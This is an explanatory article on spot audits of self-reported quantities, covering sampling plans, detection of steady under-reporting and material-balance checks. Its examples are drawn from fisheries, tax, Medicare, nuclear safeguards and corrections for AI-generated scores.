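# Spot audits of self-reported quantities and the detection of systematic under-reporting

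## What is a spot audit, and what can it show?

A spot audit checks a random sample of the figures a party has reported about itself. The auditor recalculates or remeasures the sampled figures and uses the results to judge how far to trust the rest. Public bodies and accounting firms use spot audits when there are too many self-reported figures to check in full, as with tax returns, fish landings, medical claims and stocks of nuclear material. Auditors could also use them to check the test results that AI developers publish about their own models.

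Suppose a fishing company files 1,000 landing records in a year, each giving the weight of fish that one boat brought ashore. The company is the declarant, the party that reports a quantity about itself. An auditor picks 50 of the records at random and establishes each weight independently, for example from the buyer's scale. One record has a declared value of 480 kg and an audited value of 500 kg. The discrepancy, audited value minus declared value, is +20 kg, and a positive discrepancy means that the declarant reported too little. If the 50 discrepancies average +15 kg, multiplying by 1,000 records gives an estimate of 15 tonnes missing from the year's declarations. The auditor can also calculate a margin of error for this estimate, since a different 50 records would have given a somewhat different average.

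The auditor draws the sample from a list called the sampling frame. This list must be complete, because an unrecorded landing cannot be selected. *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the sampling standard of Britain's Financial Reporting Council, requires auditors to obtain evidence that the list is complete. It also requires them to count an item as wrong if they cannot check it by any suitable means, for instance because the paperwork is missing. Otherwise, a declarant could pass an audit by losing documents that would reveal under-reporting.

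### Random selection and selection on suspicion

The auditor can draw conclusions about the 950 unopened records because the other 50 were picked at random. A random sample contains roughly the same proportion of false records as the full list, and probability theory gives the likely size of the difference. The auditor may sample large landings more heavily than small ones, as long as every record has a known chance of selection and the results are weighted to match.

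Tax authorities mostly audit returns that look wrong, rather than a random sample. Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, reported that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examined over 700,000 individual returns a year in this way. Its former programme of random audits had covered about 50,000 returns every three years or so. Selecting suspicious returns makes sense for recovering money, but the results do not generalise to the returns that were not selected.

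In a hypothetical case from Erard, a tax agency flags every return that claims more than $1,000 in charitable donations. An examiner looks through the flagged returns, finds that half have proper receipts attached, and sends only the other half to audit. Those audits find that donations were overstated by 25% on average. An analyst who does not know about the receipts then assumes that the unaudited half also overstated by 25%, when those claims were sound. The analyst could not have discovered the mistake from the recorded data, because the receipts were never entered in the agency's database.

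Erard's estimate for the US estate tax suggests how much the choice of which returns to audit can distort the result. Taxpayers filed 59,176 estate tax returns in 1992. The IRS audited roughly 10,200 of them, and the average audit added $54,739 to the bill. Applying that average to every return would put the total shortfall at about $3.2 billion. Erard's statistical model, which corrects for how the IRS picked its cases, put it at $1.5 billion. The correction depends on assumptions about how examiners choose returns, which a random draw does not need.

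Random audits can also help the IRS choose its ordinary audits, because they show which features of a return go with under-reporting, as the W. P. Carey School of Business explained in *Closing the gap* (2007). Outsiders may want to verify that the selection was random. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) opened one such inquiry after a media outlet reported that the IRS might not have chosen taxpayers at random for its research audits. The inquiry led to TIGTA's report *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022).

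### Three kinds of wrong figure

A declared value can be wrong because of random error, unintended systematic error, or deliberate misreporting. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the nuclear material that states declare, gives standard definitions of the first two. Random errors scatter on both sides of the true value, and their average approaches zero as measurements accumulate. A systematic error stays the same from one measurement to the next, so repetition does not reduce it. Deliberate misreporting differs from both in intent. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 240 (Updated October 2024)* (2024), the Irish auditing standard on fraud, separates fraud from error by whether the underlying act was intentional and involved deception.

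Suppose that three landings really weighed 400, 500 and 600 kg, and that the auditor measures them correctly.

| Cause of the wrong figures | Declared values (kg) | Discrepancies (kg) | Average discrepancy (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreadings in both directions | 410, 490, 600 | −10, +10, 0 | 0 |
| A scale that reads 3% low | 388, 485, 582 | +12, +15, +18 | +15 |
| A skipper who takes 3% off | 388, 485, 582 | +12, +15, +18 | +15 |

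With enough records, an auditor can establish that declared weights tend to be lower than audited weights, which is systematic under-reporting in the statistical sense. The auditor cannot determine why from the weights alone, because a faulty scale and a dishonest skipper can produce the same numbers. The auditor's own scale might also read high, since the audited value is a measurement too. Audited values can also be too low. According to Erard, the IRS had to make a substantial correction to the results of its random audits for violations that the auditors had failed to detect.

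Honest bookkeeping mistakes can fall mostly in one direction. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1988 report of the US National Research Council, reviews studies of errors in company accounts. Errors in accounts receivable (the money that customers owe) tended to be overstatements, errors in accounts payable tended to be understatements, and errors in inventory went both ways about equally often. But a survey of one large accounting firm's audits found that unintentional human error was the most likely cause of wrong entries. For example, if a customer pays in full and a clerk forgets to record the payment, the books overstate the debt by 100%, whereas forgetting to record a payment never understates the debt. The accounts in these studies contained unusually many errors, so they are a poor guide to how common errors are.

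Agencies that run large random audits distinguish errors from fraud. Medicare, the US public health insurer, pays claims that doctors and hospitals submit, and reviewers compare a random sample of the claims with the medical records. CMS, the agency in charge, warns that the resulting rate of improper payments is not a "fraud rate". An older version of CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* explains that reviewers who see scattered claims often cannot see any one provider's billing pattern, which is where signs of fraud would appear. Random selection makes the sample representative, but here it also leaves reviewers with less evidence of intent.

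Britain's tax authority, HMRC, publishes a breakdown of unpaid tax by behaviour. In *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), carelessness accounts for 35%, error for 16% and evasion for 12%. The previous year's edition, *Tax gaps* (2025), calls the breakdown illustrative and says it draws on management information, assumptions and expert judgement, so it should not be read as something auditors measured.

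To show that a tendency to under-report is intentional, an auditor has to look at more than the size of the discrepancies. The FRC requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every misstatement in a sample, and suggests looking for a common feature such as a location, a product line or a period. If the fishing company's discrepancies appeared only in weeks when its quota was nearly exhausted, a faulty scale would be a poor explanation. That pattern would support a case for intent, but the auditor would probably need documents and interviews as well.

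### Which direction matters

The declarant's incentive determines which discrepancies an auditor should worry about. A fisher with a quota gains by understating the catch. A taxpayer gains by understating income and overstating deductions on the same return. In nuclear safeguards, the danger is usually a declared value that is too high, because someone has removed material without changing the books. Accountants and nuclear inspectors commonly subtract the other way round, declared minus audited, so that an overstatement is positive.

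An AI developer may gain from reporting a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack, and a low count of incidents. It may also gain from reporting a high score on a test of safeguards, the measures that keep users from misusing a model. A positive discrepancy is therefore the warning sign for the dangerous-capability score, and a negative one for the safeguard score. The auditor should decide which direction to test for each figure before seeing the sample. If the auditor decides afterwards, a chance discrepancy in either direction can raise an alarm, and a test designed to flag 1% of honest declarants would flag about 2%.

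The direction of the suspected error also affects how to draw the sample. Company auditors often sample individual dollars of the declared total and then examine the entries those dollars belong to, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. This works well against overstatement, because inflating an entry raises its chance of selection, but it works badly against under-reporting. If a company declares a 500 kg landing as 50 kg, that landing has a tenth of the chance of selection it should have, and a landing declared as zero has none. The National Research Council's report therefore advises auditors to examine entries of zero separately.

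Even when people have an incentive to under-report, some over-report. In Erard's data, nearly a quarter of the audited estate tax returns overstated the tax due, while 66% understated it, by amounts about twice as large. Anyone estimating the total shortfall has to subtract the overpayments, even though they may be of little interest to an investigator.

### Detecting, estimating and deterring

An auditor may want to find out whether any entries are false, estimate the total error, or discourage misreporting. A sample that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

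A single clearly false entry can be enough for detection, so the auditor needs a sample large enough to include one and a measurement good enough to recognise it. IAEA inspectors plan for three degrees of falsification, in which an item is missing all or most of its declared material, part of it, or only a small fraction. A quick yes-or-no test, such as checking whether a container gives off radiation, can expose an empty container, but detecting a small shortfall requires precise measurement. Inspectors may therefore divide a sample among methods and use the most precise and costly one on only a few items.

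An audit that estimates total error needs a sample large enough to give a precise result. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* estimates Medicare's improper payments for fiscal year 2025 at 6.55% of the total, or $28.83 billion, based on a stratified random sample (one drawn separately from different groups of claims). An earlier sample of about 6,000 claims was large enough to estimate a national rate, but not separate rates for each contractor or type of service. CMS now samples about 37,500. Estimation is difficult when nearly all entries are correct. In a typical set of receivables from the accounting studies, 2.4% of entries were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain two or three errors on average, and sometimes none. If the sample contains no errors, the estimated total error is zero, and the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero too, which is plainly too confident.

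A deterrent audit works through what declarants expect, so it can take effect before anyone checks a record. The precision of the result matters less than the chance of a check, the penalty for being caught and declarants' inability to predict which records will be checked. At some nuclear fuel plants, for example, the operator files its operating data in near real time, and IAEA inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. Even a small sample can deter if the penalty is severe. A large random audit could produce an excellent estimate without deterring anyone if declarants didn't know about it and faced no penalty.

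### False alarms and missed cases

Any rule for acting on a sample can raise a false alarm or miss real misreporting. The false alarm probability is the chance that the audit raises an alarm against an honest declarant, for example because the sample happened to include several landings with unlucky misreadings. The detection probability is the chance that it raises an alarm when misreporting of a stated size is present. For a given sample, requiring more evidence before raising an alarm reduces both probabilities. The FRC treats missing a misstatement as the auditor's main concern, since a false alarm in a company audit usually leads only to extra work. A false alarm is more serious when it means a public accusation, and the IAEA generally sets its false alarm probability very low, at 1% for example.

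Even a 1% false alarm probability can produce many false accusations. Suppose that ten of 1,000 declarants misreport, and that an audit has a detection probability of 90% and a false alarm probability of 1%. On average, it would flag nine of the ten offenders and about ten honest declarants. An alarm is therefore better treated as grounds for escalation (a fuller check that may extend to every item) than as proof of misreporting. Similarly, under the FRC's standard, an auditor whose sample gives no reasonable basis for a conclusion can extend the testing or ask management to investigate.

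The IAEA separates detection into two steps, drawing a false record and recognising it as false. If ten of the fishing company's 1,000 records are false, a random draw of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one. If the auditor's check recognises a false record only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 22%. A clean sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that the company doesn't have ten false records. It is much stronger evidence that the company doesn't have a hundred, because the chance of drawing none of those would be less than 1 in 200.

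## How many items must be checked to catch false entries?

Suppose that an auditor who opens one of the fishing company's 1,000 landing records can always tell whether it is true or false. The company has falsified d of the N records, and the auditor opens n at random. The audit misses everything only if all d false records are among the N − n that stay closed. The first false record stays closed with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − n − 1 closed places remain among the other N − 1 records, so the second stays closed with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the d factors gives the hypergeometric probability of a complete miss:

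P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

This is awkward to solve for n. But each factor is a little smaller than the one before it, so putting the first factor in place of all the others gives a simpler expression, (1 − n/N)^d, which slightly overstates the chance of a miss. Setting it equal to β, the chance of a complete miss that the auditor is willing to accept, and rearranging gives

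n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up.

For 1,000 records and β = 5%, the results are as follows.

| False records | Checks by the formula | Checks by the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 30 | 29 |
| 50 | 59 | 57 |
| 10 | 259 | 258 |
| 5 | 451 | 450 |
| 1 | 950 | 950 |

Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three checks compared with the approximate one in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

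The auditor does not know d, so for planning it is set to the smallest number of false entries that the auditor wants to be confident of catching. The table shows how much the required sample size depends on this number. Checking enough records to catch a company that falsifies one in twenty takes an afternoon or two, but catching a company that falsifies only five in the whole year requires opening nearly half the files.

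A rule such as "check 5% of the records" is a poor guide to how good an audit is. If 1% of the entries are false, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of finding one in a list of 100, about a 40% chance in a list of 1,000, and a better than 99% chance in a list of 10,000. When 5% of the entries are false, about 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the list has 1,000 records or a million. But if the number of false entries stays fixed as the list grows, the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to the list. With five false records among 10,000, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 4,508 checks.

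### How nuclear inspectors choose d

The IAEA derives d from the amount of material that would matter if it went missing. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's glossary sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, and at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors divide this amount, M, by the average content of one container, x, and round up. The result is the smallest number of containers that a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. A state that empties containers completely has no reason to empty more than that, since each additional one adds a chance of discovery. (It could instead skim a little from a great many containers, which calls for precise measurement and a different kind of test.)

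A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) works through three stocks at fuel plants, with β = 5% each time.

| Stock | Items | Content per item | Amount that matters | Items to check | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, first stock | 12,000 | 20 kg | 1,500 kg | 470 | 3.9% |
| Uranium, second stock | 47,760 | 5 kg | 1,500 kg | 475 | 1.0% |
| Plutonium in mixed-oxide powder | 360 | 0.375 kg | 8 kg | 48 | 13.3% |

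The second uranium stock has four times as many items as the first, but each holds a quarter as much, so a diverter would have to empty four times as many to take the same amount. These effects nearly cancel, so the inspectors check almost the same number of items in both stocks. In the plutonium stock, emptying about 22 containers would be enough, so the inspectors have to check a much larger share of the items.

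Inspectors sometimes aim for less than 95%. The glossary lists low, medium and high verification levels, with intended detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. For the plutonium powder, with d = 22, the formula gives 4, 12 and 36 items. The actual probability is at most the intended one, because the formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false item they select. If they recognise one only half the time, they need about twice as many checks to reach the same probability. With five false items and a 40% chance of recognising each, checking the entire list would detect the diversion only 92% of the time.

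The formula also assumes that all containers in a stock hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and the diverter empties as few containers as possible. Inspectors then need a larger sample, because there are fewer emptied containers to find. If 16 of the 360 powder containers held 0.5 kg each, emptying those 16 would yield 8 kg, and the 95% sample would rise from 46 (the figure for d = 22) to 62.

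The same reasoning applies to under-reporting, with x as the most that a single entry could hide. Suppose the fisheries authority wants to detect 10 missing tonnes. If a boat could land 2 tonnes more than it declares, five false records could hide that amount, and the auditor would need 451 checks. If no boat could hide more than 200 kg, the company would need 50 false records, and 59 checks would be enough. The auditor should base x on a physical limit, such as the capacity of the hold, because the declared weights are the figures in doubt.

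### What a clean sample leaves possible

If a share p of a long list is false, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is about (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After n clean checks, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than 3/n of the entries are false, a result called the rule of three. The limit is about 5% after 59 clean checks, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule is useful because the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero when every check is clean.

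A limit of 5% still allows a lot of cheating. If 40 of the fishing company's records were false, 59 checks would find none of them about 8% of the time. At 500 kg a record, the audit would miss 20 tonnes of unreported fish in those cases. The rule also limits only the number of false entries, not how large each one is.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a list with more false entries than the limit would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% probability that the list is sound, which would also depend on how likely falsification was before anyone checked. The rule sets the limit somewhat too high when the sample is a large part of the list. After 300 clean checks on a list of 1,000, the rule gives a limit of ten false entries, while the exact calculation gives eight.

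### Allowing for honest mistakes

So far, the auditor has rejected a declaration on finding a single false entry. This rule works badly if honest declarants make mistakes. If careful clerks get 1% of landing records wrong, an auditor who checks 59 of a company's 1,000 records would reject 46% of these honest companies.

The usual remedy is an acceptance number, the largest number of wrong items in the sample at which the auditor still accepts the declaration. Raising it from zero to three requires a larger sample, because the auditor still wants to reject a list of 1,000 with 50 wrong items. The hypergeometric calculation gives a sample of 146. The table compares the two plans.

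| Wrong records in the list | Accepted: 59 checks, none wrong allowed | Accepted: 146 checks, up to three wrong allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | over 99% |
| 10 | 54% | 96% |
| 20 | 29% | 67% |
| 30 | 16% | 34% |
| 50 | 4% | 5% |

In quality engineering, an operating characteristic curve plots the probability of accepting a list against its true error rate. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the tolerable error rate and then drop straight to zero. Only a full check can achieve this, but the larger sample comes closer than the smaller one. Both plans almost always reject the list with 50 wrong records, but the larger sample wrongly rejects only about 4% of the careful companies. It needs two and a half times as many checks to do this. A single "confidence" figure doesn't show this difference, so an auditor should publish the whole curve, or at least two points on it.

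An acceptance number can also protect a dishonest declarant. A company that makes no honest mistakes but deliberately falsifies ten records passes the second plan 96% of the time. Auditors should therefore keep investigating the wrong entries they find, even after accepting the declaration. Three small errors in different directions are unremarkable, but three large landings declared as small ones deserve a closer look, even though three errors are within the limit.

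The IAEA's 1982 manual uses an acceptance number of zero because that requires the fewest checks. This is workable partly because inspectors count an item as defective only when the difference is too large for measurement error to explain. A single defect also need not lead to an accusation. According to the manual, inspectors would most likely start by working out its effect on the plant's accounts, and the current glossary provides for a follow-up sample.

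The International Plant Protection Convention's standard for inspecting plant shipments, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), sets out the same choices as separate parameters: the acceptance number, the level of infestation to detect, the confidence level and the efficacy of detection. An auditor can also sample in two stages, drawing a second sample only if a small first one is inconclusive. ISO 28596 (2022) offers a two-stage scheme for financial auditing and lot inspection that adjusts the sample size to what the auditor already knows about the declarant.

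### Dividing the list

Suppose that 100 of the company's records come from large boats and could each hide 2 tonnes, while 900 come from small boats and could each hide 200 kg. An auditor who samples them all as one list needs 451 checks, because just five false records from large boats would hide 10 tonnes. Sampling the two groups separately, as strata, reduces the total to 99 checks, with 46 for the large boats and 53 for the small ones.

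A company can't improve its chance of escaping detection by splitting its under-reporting between the two strata to stay under the threshold in each. If it hides 4 tonnes in two large-boat records and 6 tonnes in 30 small-boat records, the auditor has a 29% chance of missing the first group and a 16% chance of missing the second, but a less than 5% chance of missing both. The IAEA manual proves the general result. When inspectors set each stratum's sample by the formula, the chance of finding nothing in a stratum is β raised to the fraction of M taken from it. These fractions add up to one, so multiplying the chances across all strata gives β. In the manual's example, a diverter takes 1,500 kg of uranium from five strata, each with at least a 30% chance of escaping notice, but goes completely undetected only 4.4% of the time. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*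 (Sanborn, 1981) derives smaller samples for more precise measurements that keep this property.

The proof assumes that a diverter can take any fraction of a container and that inspectors always recognize a false item, but neither assumption holds exactly. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, used made-up but realistic figures for an enrichment plant to find the mixture of materials a diverter would do best to take. To get a significant quantity from the enriched stock alone, the diverter had to take 75 kg of uranium-235, which meant tampering with at least two cylinders holding 60 kg each. Inspectors measured 44 of the 500 cylinders, so taking 37.5 kg from each of two carried about a 17% risk of detection. The best mixture cut the risk to 11.2% by taking 59.8 kg of uranium-235 from the enriched stock, just under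 the contents of one cylinder, and the rest from depleted uranium. Splitting a diversion between materials can therefore lower the risk of detection somewhat, and inspectors who care about the total across a site need to calculate the detection probability for the site as a whole.

Financial auditors divide the total further by sampling individual dollars, a method they call monetary unit sampling. If $50,000 of a declared $1 million is fictitious, each draw has at least a 5% chance of landing on a false invoice, so 59 draws give a 95% chance of catching at least one. This holds whether the $50,000 is spread across two invoices or two hundred. The chance is higher if an invoice is only partly inflated, because drawing any dollar in it, real or fictitious, leads the auditor to the error.

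The IAEA manual derives nearly the same rule from game theory. The allocation of checks that leaves the diverter's best option as poor as possible is proportional to the amount of material in each stratum. For the two uranium stocks, this gives 479 and 477 items, compared with 470 and 475 from the ordinary formula. To use size-proportional selection against under-reporting, an auditor needs a measure of size that the declarant cannot shrink, such as hold capacity or days at sea.

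### Sampling where under-reporting would hide

Checking only the entries that report something can make a bad record look excellent. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to sort 35,618 job postings into remote and on-site work. Within every group of similar postings, the model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the on-site jobs as remote, so anyone who checked only the jobs labelled remote would have thought the labels were accurate. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid better than the ones it caught, so the estimated pay gap between remote and on-site jobs was nearly 40% too low.

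Under-reporting poses the same difficulty, because the fishing company's worst records may be trips for which it declared no catch. Farahat's remedy is to sample both groups, most heavily where missed cases are most likely.

To estimate a total from such an uneven sample, the auditor weights each checked record by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 records declare a catch of zero, and the auditor checks half of them and finds 5,000 kg of unreported fish. The auditor checks 45 of the other 900 records, or one in twenty, and finds 90 kg. Each checked zero record represents two records, and each of the other checked records represents twenty, so the estimate is 2 × 5,000 + 20 × 90 = 11,800 kg. Multiplying the plain average of the 95 discrepancies by 1,000 would give almost 54,000 kg.

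When sampling weights are large, a single record can change the estimate a lot. If one of the 45 ordinary records had been under-reported by another 500 kg, the estimate would have risen by 10 tonnes. In Farahat's audit, a single reading could represent 300 postings, and that thinly sampled group contributed most of the uncertainty. Sampling suspicious entries heavily is a good way to find false ones, but an auditor who also wants to estimate a total needs to check enough of the ordinary ones too.

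### Records that come in groups

All of these calculations assume that the auditor draws records independently. Checking ten records on each of six boats is often cheaper than visiting a different boat for every record. But one skipper's records tend to be alike, and if the skipper falsifies everything, checking ten of them reveals little more than checking one. Suppose that one boat in twenty falsifies all its records. Fifty-nine records from 59 different boats would include a false one about 95% of the time. Sixty records from six boats would do so only about 26% of the time, because the auditor has in effect made six checks.

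Records from the same group are usually neither fully independent nor complete duplicates. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records from each group and ρ is the correlation between records in the same group. With ten records from each boat and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 60 records carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

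Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, when they tested whether AI models do better on a public coding benchmark than on similar problems outside it. Their 100 matched pairs of problems came from only ten software projects. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 10 percentage points higher on the benchmark problems. When they treated the pairs as independent, the 95% interval for this gap ran from −3 to +23 points. When they resampled whole projects first and then pairs within each project, it ran from about −13 to +33. By that measure, the 100 pairs gave about as much precision as 30 independent ones. More pairs from the same ten projects would have narrowed the interval only a little, because the sample had too few projects.

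## How is a small but steady under-statement detected?

A declarant can hide a large amount by understating every entry slightly, so that no single entry looks false. Suppose that the fishing company lands 500 tonnes over its 1,000 records and understates each weight by 3%. Its declarations total 485 tonnes, which is 15 tonnes too low. Suppose also that honest crews estimate weights at sea and are typically off by about 10% in either direction.

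An auditor who looks only for plainly false entries learns little from these records. If the auditor flags any record that is more than 30% too low, a sample of 121 records will contain at least one flagged record about 34% of the time for this company, compared with about 15% for an honest one. Averaging works much better because the honest errors mostly cancel out, while the 3% under-statement remains.

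### Testing the mean discrepancy

The auditor draws n records at random and expresses each discrepancy as a percentage of the audited weight. The mean of these percentages estimates the company's average under-reporting. Their standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely single records scatter around the mean, is 10% here. The standard error, σ/√n, measures how much the mean typically varies from sample to sample. With 121 records, it is 10%/11, or 0.91%.

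The test is one-sided, so the auditor raises an alarm only if the mean is above an alarm line set z_α standard errors above zero, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a false alarm probability α of 5%, z_α is 1.645, which puts the alarm line at 1.5%.

To choose the sample size, the auditor also needs β, the acceptable chance of missing a bias of size δ. If the company really under-reports by δ, the sample means scatter around δ, and the auditor misses the bias whenever the mean falls below the alarm line. Keeping that chance down to β requires the line to lie z_β standard errors below δ. The whole distance from zero to δ must therefore be z_α + z_β standard errors:

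δ = (z_α + z_β)σ/√n, and so n = ((z_α + z_β)σ/δ)²

With both error probabilities at 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes.

| Steady under-reporting | Checks if σ = 10% | Checks if σ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 11 |
| 3% | 121 | 31 |
| 2% | 271 | 68 |
| 1% | 1,083 | 271 |
| 0.5% | 4,329 | 1,083 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many checks, while halving the spread cuts the number needed to a quarter. An auditor who wants to detect small biases should therefore try to reduce the spread before adding more checks, for instance by comparing weights taken at the same stage of processing. Lowering the false alarm probability from 5% to 1% has a smaller effect, raising the sample needed to detect a 3% bias from 121 to 176.

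The 1,083 checks calculated for a 1% bias exceed the company's 1,000 records. However, 520 checks are enough if the auditor only wants to know whether this year's total is too low and the audited weights are exact. All the uncertainty then comes from the unaudited records, so the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), the finite population correction. If the auditor wants to know whether the company habitually under-reports, the honest errors in this year's records also add uncertainty, because they vary by chance. Auditing all 1,000 records would then detect a habitual 1% under-statement only 94% of the time.

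### Correcting the declared total

Once the auditor has the sample, it can also be used to correct the declared total. The difference estimator adds the average discrepancy, in kilograms, for every record on the list:

corrected total = declared total + N × mean discrepancy

The ratio estimator scales the declared total up by the proportion found in the sample:

corrected total = declared total × (sum of audited values / sum of declared values in the sample)

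Suppose the auditor's 50 records happen to be small landings, with a declared sum of 19,400 kg and an audited sum of 20,000 kg. The mean discrepancy is 12 kg, so the difference estimator gives 485 + 12 = 497 tonnes. The ratio estimator gives 485 × 20,000/19,400 = 500 tonnes, which is the true total, because the company takes the same percentage off each landing. If the company had instead taken a flat 15 kg off each landing, the difference estimator would have been exact and the ratio estimator would have given about 504 tonnes.

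Both are far better than ignoring the declared figures. The plain average of the 50 audited weights is 400 kg, which would give a total of only 400 tonnes. Using the declarations helps because the margin of error then depends on how much the discrepancies vary, and they vary much less than the landings. If landings have a standard deviation of 200 kg and discrepancies one of 50 kg, a sample of 50 gives the total a standard error of about 28 tonnes without the declarations and 7 tonnes with them. Reaching 7 tonnes with the audited weights alone would take about 460 checks. Even dishonest declarations are therefore useful, as long as the auditor can measure how far off they tend to be.

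### The same correction for AI-generated scores

Researchers now use language models to grade essays, label texts and score the answers of other AI models. These scores cost little, but they may be systematically too high or too low. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method, PPI, that corrects for this bias with a small number of human labels. The estimate is the average of all the model's scores plus the average of (human label − model score) over the labelled items.

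The PPI estimate is the difference estimator divided by N, with the model's score in place of the declared value and the human label in place of the audited value. The paper that introduced PPI notes the match, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the formula to survey statistics of the 1970s. The correction works even if the scores are poor, because the model's average error appears in both terms and cancels. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the method to opinion research, combining predicted answers for a large file of people with real interviews of a small sample of them.

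A variant called PPI++ lets the researcher decide how much to rely on the cheap scores. In the terms of an audit, it estimates the true mean per record as

audited mean in the sample + w × (declared mean over the whole list − declared mean in the sample)

With w = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with w = 0 it doesn't use the declarations. The researcher sets w to minimize the variance, so it is close to 1 when the scores are good and shrinks towards 0 when they are poor. According to Mozer, this estimator also has an older equivalent, the generalized regression estimator, in which w is the slope of a regression of true values on predicted ones.

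Researchers often check that a model's scores agree well with those of human raters and then run their statistical tests on the model's scores alone, without the correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows in simulations that this produces too many false findings, and that for many measures of agreement the risk peaks when agreement is "almost perfect". This is consistent with the arithmetic of the mean test, in which a very small bias can look highly significant when the sample is large and the scatter is low. Arawjo's software applies the correction and requires at least 15 human labels. In one example, it uses 25 labels to correct the scores of three AI models on 80 test items each. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends the method when the squared correlation between human and model scores is at least 0.4, and advises against using the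 model at all when it is below 0.2.

A single correction for everyone can mislead an auditor who wants to compare groups. Suppose the company's old boats under-report by 20 kg a landing and its new boats report accurately. Adding the same fleet-wide correction to both leaves the gap between them wrong by 20 kg, because the correction cancels in the comparison. More checks would not reduce this error. Mozer warns of the same bias in experiments where a model scores the treated and untreated groups differently. The auditor can fix it by estimating a separate correction for each group, which takes more labels.

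These corrections rely on the auditor choosing items at random, so they fail if the declarant knows in advance which records the auditor will open. A company could report those records honestly and understate the rest. The mean discrepancy would then be near zero, and the total would not be corrected.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear safeguards have to detect small, steady losses among very large flows of material. For each accounting period, a plant's operator measures what was there at the start, what came in, what went out and what remains. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is what fails to add up:

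MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts a year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. It should end the year with 110 kg. If someone removes 8 kg, an honest count of the closing stock gives 102 kg and a MUF of 8 kg. An operator who wants to hide the loss can declare a closing stock of 110 kg, which makes the MUF zero.

Inspectors therefore remeasure a random sample of items and compare the results with the operator's. For each kind of item, they scale up the differences (operator minus inspector) from the sample to all items. They then add up these totals with the same signs as in the material balance, minus for closing stock and shipments and plus for the rest. The sum is the D statistic. In the example, the operator has overstated the closing stock by 8 kg, so D is −8 kg on average, and subtracting it from MUF adds back the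 missing 8 kg. MUF − D is the inspectors' estimate of the missing material. It is another difference estimator, in which the sampled remeasurements correct the operator's account.

*Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes the usual procedure as two tests. Inspectors first use D to check the operator's figures against their own. If they find no significant difference, they then use the operator's figures to test whether MUF is too large.

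#### Why measurement error limits what can be detected

MUF is never exactly zero, even at an honest plant, because every term in it is a measurement. Material also settles in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. If MUF has a standard deviation of 5 kg at the plant above, the smallest loss that a test can detect with false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities of 5% each is 3.29 × 5, or about 16 kg. That is about twice the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity of plutonium. If a plant ten times larger has ten times the measurement error, the smallest detectable loss is about 164 kg. A loss of 8 kg there would raise the alarm only about 7% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

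Closing the books more often can help against a sudden theft, since less material passes through between counts. It helps less against someone who takes a few hundred grams a month. Inspectors can add up the monthly results, but any error common to every month accumulates along with the losses.

In 2005, 29.6 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at Sellafield, a nuclear site in Britain. The Atomic Energy Authority said that the plant's figures were within international standards for measurement accuracy and that nothing suggested a real loss. Both points may well have been right, but a discrepancy within the expected error does not rule out a real loss of the same size.

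The auditor of the fishing company faces the same limit. If the auditor's scale reads 1% high, an honest company will appear to under-report by 1%, and an auditor who makes 1,083 checks will raise a false alarm 95% of the time. More checks make the false alarm even more likely. *Introducing Robust Statistics in the Uncertainty Quantification of Nuclear Safeguards Measurements* describes how safeguards analysts split the error into a part that varies from item to item within an inspection period and a part that varies between periods. Averaging does not reduce the shared part, so if it has a standard deviation of σ_s, the standard error of the mean becomes

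√(σ²/n + σ_s²)

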